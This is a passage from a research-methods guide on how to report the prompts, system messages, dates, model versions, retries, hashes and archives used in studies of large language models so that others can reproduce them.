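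If a researcher leaves the system message empty, the model's template may insert a default. The template of Dream-7B, one of the models in the paper on hidden-state refinement, inserts "You are a helpful assistant." Commercial providers can add text as well. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right answer. When he added a system message telling it to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his message had not replaced the hidden one. Researchers can easily repeat this test. If a model without tools gives the correct date, that is strong evidence that the provider supplied it, but a wrong answer does not prove that the provider added nothing.

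The statement in the paper should therefore match what the researchers know:

- "We sent no system message, and the rendered prompt contains none."
- "We sent no system message. The model's template inserted 'You are a helpful assistant.'"
- "We sent no system message. The provider may have added text that we cannot see."

Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, come close to the third version. They name the exact models, the three APIs and the month of the runs, and state that every query was a separate session. They also write that they specified no system-level prompts "beyond the task instruction". This could mean that the instruction was in the system prompt, though another passage suggests it was in the same text as the question.

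### Date, access route and model version

A date in the system message can affect a model's results, even if the user never sees it. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine downloadable models with each date in 2024 in the system message, changing nothing else. On multiple-choice tests, the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points and reached 6.1. On school mathematics problems, where the models wrote out their working, the gap averaged 7.8 points and reached 14.4.

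These figures compare the extremes of a whole year, so they overstate the difference between two ordinary days. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model on MMLU, the gap was 2.1 points, but the standard deviation between dates was only about half a point. Scores varied by almost exactly the same amount across six wordings of the system message. A researcher who keeps the system message constant but lets the date change therefore removes one source of variation and leaves in another about as large.

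No date was consistently better. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template where possible, or else fixing it and reporting it. With a commercial model, the researcher can only report when the calls took place. GPT-5.1's scores on one test varied by up to 4 points over a week, although running the test twice on the same day gave identical results. The researchers attribute this variation to the hidden date, but overnight changes to OpenAI's software could produce the same pattern.

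The access route matters because different providers can add different text to the same model's prompt. Qwen3's own template contains no date, but when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, it could give the current date. OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss through a provider that they don't need to worry about the prompt format, because the provider's software handles it. Software on a researcher's own computer can also build part of the prompt. In vLLM, a popular program for running models, the *harmony utils* code assembles the system message, can add a start date, and checks a server setting to decide whether to merge the researcher's instructions into that message. A complete record therefore names the software, its version and any settings that affect the prompt.

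A complete record also includes a date with the model's name, unless the name refers to a fixed snapshot. In November 2026, OpenAI described "chat-latest" as a snapshot in its changelog but added that the underlying model would be "regularly updated", so the name is an alias.

Until recently, researchers could also save OpenAI's "system fingerprint", the code for the server configuration that Himmelreich wished he had recorded. It could reveal a change, but nobody could use it to request an old configuration. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now marks both the fingerprint and the seed as deprecated, which means that developers should stop relying on them. Responses still include an identifier, the time, the model's name and the class of service that handled the request. Saving the whole response is easier than deciding in advance which fields will be useful. The whole request is worth saving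 too, including settings left at their defaults, because those defaults might change. OpenAI's verbosity setting, for example, defaults to "medium".

### Output format, retries and exclusions

Many APIs have a setting, separate from the prompt text, that makes the model reply in JSON, a format that divides data into named fields. The record should include this setting because it can change what the model returns. The temperature can also affect the format. At temperatures above zero, GPT-4o often left out fields for which the articles Turner and colleagues were studying gave no value, and this disrupted the script that read the answers. They set the temperature to zero for that task and explained why in their paper.

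Readers also need to know why the researchers sent any prompt again. Repeating a call after a lost connection is usually harmless, but repeating it because the answer was wrong gives the model a second chance on just the items it got wrong. Turner and colleagues repeated two runs in a new session because ChatGPT had failed to read a PDF. They also reran the nine articles with wrong answers, but they report the accuracy before and after, so readers can use the lower figure.

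A complete record includes the number of exclusions and the reasons for them. In one part of their study, Weinberger and Hozez allowed one retry, and only for one type of transmission failure. They also removed four records from a trial in which a fault had stopped the script before it sent any request, and they disclosed this before the main comparison began. In the invented study, the researchers could write, "Seven of 600 replies contained no number; we counted them as missing." If all seven were about the same story, they should report that too, because the model may have been refusing to judge it.

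### Checking a published prompt against the log

Printed prompts can differ from the ones the researchers used, for instance because someone copied an old draft into the appendix. Weinberger and Hozez guarded against this in their study of coding agents, which compared 18 wordings of the instructions for 24 programming tasks. Their appendix prints all 18 versions in full for one task, each with a short SHA-256 hash.

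SHA-256 is a hash function, a procedure that turns text of any length into a fixed-length code, normally written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, and adding even one space changes the code completely. When the researchers run a prompt, their log stores its hash. A script later hashes each prompt in the appendix and compares the result with the log, so an outdated copy will not match.

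In this study, telling an agent to develop several approaches before choosing one made it write more reasoning with all four wordings the researchers tried, but the size of the effect depended on the wording. The concise wording multiplied the amount of reasoning by 3.0 and the verbose one by 6.7. Someone who repeated the experiment from only a description of the prompt would probably find an effect in the same direction but of a different size.

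A matching hash proves only that two texts are byte-for-byte identical, not that the text reached the model, that the log is accurate or that the log includes every run. One prompt in the appendix has a hash although the researchers never ran it on the task shown, and they label it as not run. It also has the same hash as a prompt from another condition, because the two templates produced the same text for that task. The log therefore has to record the condition separately.

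The hashes also cover only the instructions that the researchers wrote. A hash of each complete request would have included the system message and tool descriptions that the agent software added. These additions came to 1,147 to 1,642 tokens in one program and 15,983 to 20,330 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers' instructions made up less than 5% of the input in the first program and less than 1% in Claude Code. The article describes the added text mainly by its size, so readers need the logged requests to see the full prompt.

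The appendix prints only twelve characters of each hash. That is plenty for catching mistakes, since the chance that two different prompts share them is about one in 280 trillion, but it is not enough to rule out fraud. Someone could generate variants of two different prompts and would expect to find a pair whose hashes share those characters after roughly twenty million attempts, which takes an ordinary computer less than a minute. Publishing all 64 characters removes this weakness.

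### When researchers cannot publish the full prompt

An agent's prompt grows as it works, because the results of each step become part of the input for the next. The researcher can therefore save the full prompt only after the run. Baltes and colleagues recommend publishing every message and tool call in order, with the inputs and results of each call. They cite Bouzenia and Pradel, who converted the records of three programming agents to a common format and released 120 runs containing 2,822 exchanges with models. Such a record also shows which instructions the agent used, since a project may contain an instruction file that the agent never opened.

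Researchers who use a chat window cannot see the hidden system message. The best substitute is an export of the whole conversation, with the date, the product, the subscription plan, the model selected and whether memory was on. If the provider publishes a version of its system message, the researcher can archive a copy from the day of the study. Users sometimes persuade a model to recite its hidden instructions, but the model may invent or omit parts, so a paper should describe such text as unverified. Researchers can also repeat some of the questions through the API, which gives others a comparison they can rerun but does not show what the chat window added.

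Sending a commercial model a prompt that contains personal data, such as a patient's notes, discloses the data to a company even before publication. *GUIDE-LLM* asks whether participants consented to this and what the provider keeps. In the published version, researchers can replace names and other details with placeholders and mark every change. Placeholders can affect the answers, so it helps to write and run a few fictional cases in the same format and publish those prompts in full. Readers can then test those exact prompts. An archive with controlled access can hold the originals if the consent allows it.

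A hash lets researchers commit to a private prompt without revealing it. An auditor who later sees the original can use the hash to check whether anyone has changed it. But an outsider who knows everything in the prompt except a patient's name could try thousands of names until the hash matched. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing prevents this if the researchers keep the string secret. They also need to save it so that the auditor can check the hash.

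Copyrighted questions are easier to handle, because other researchers can often buy or borrow them. The paper can identify the edition and question numbers. The archive can hold the template, the code that inserts each question, and a hash of every rendered prompt. Someone with a legal copy can then rebuild the prompts and use the hashes to confirm that they match the originals exactly, including spacing.

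If a prompt contains material that could help someone build a weapon, the best substitute for publishing that material is to have an independent body inspect it, as in the STREAM standard, and to publish the general instructions. Outsiders still have to trust that body, and no form of reporting can avoid this.

### Test items that become training data

Publishing a test can spoil it for later models, whose training data may include the answers. Researchers can still repeat the original experiment on the original snapshot, because its training is over, but the problem affects attempts to extend the result to newer models. Those attempts become more important as providers withdraw old snapshots.

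Grander and colleagues used two classic psychological tasks that models had very probably seen in training. As precautions, they changed the story in one of them, a puzzle about testing a rule, to involve airline passengers instead of cards, and they told the models not to use "any knowledge of benchmark tasks, well-known puzzles, or psychological instruments". The new story is the more convincing precaution, because an instruction cannot remove what a model has learned, and this one suggests that the question comes from a known test. The human participants did not receive the instruction, which also made the comparison between people and models less exact.

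A better compromise is to write more items than the study needs and split them at random into two sets. The researchers run both and publish one in full with its results. They keep the other private, publish its hash, and either release it after a fixed period or give it to people who want to test a new model. If a later model does much better on the public set than on the private one, it has probably seen the public items. But running the private set through a commercial API sends it to the provider, so it may not stay private forever. Researchers can usually publish instructions and templates immediately, because these contain no answers.

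### Paper, appendix and archive

A journal article has no room for 600 rendered prompts, and few readers would want them there. Different readers need different parts of the record, so where each part goes should probably depend on who will use it.

| Place | Contents |
|---|---|
| Main text | The exact question and answer options; whether there was a system message; the model's full name, access route and dates; the number of runs; retries and exclusions that affect the result |
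| Appendix | The complete system message, templates and few-shot examples in order; one rendered prompt; all settings; the parsing rule |
| Archived repository | Every item, rendered prompt and raw response as plain files; the order of options for each call; tool descriptions and inserted documents; the code, logs and hashes |

The main text should include the exact question, even if it omits the rest of the prompt, because readers need it to judge what the result means. Anything a reviewer would want to examine should go in the appendix, since reviewers may not open a repository. The repository should be a fixed, dated deposit, because authors can edit or delete an ordinary project page.

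If a prompt is kept in three copies, the copies can differ, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's two sets of instructions did. A script that builds the appendix from the experiment's own files, as Weinberger and Hozez's did, avoids most such mistakes. If the copies still differ, readers should trust the logged requests, which are the closest record of what the model received.
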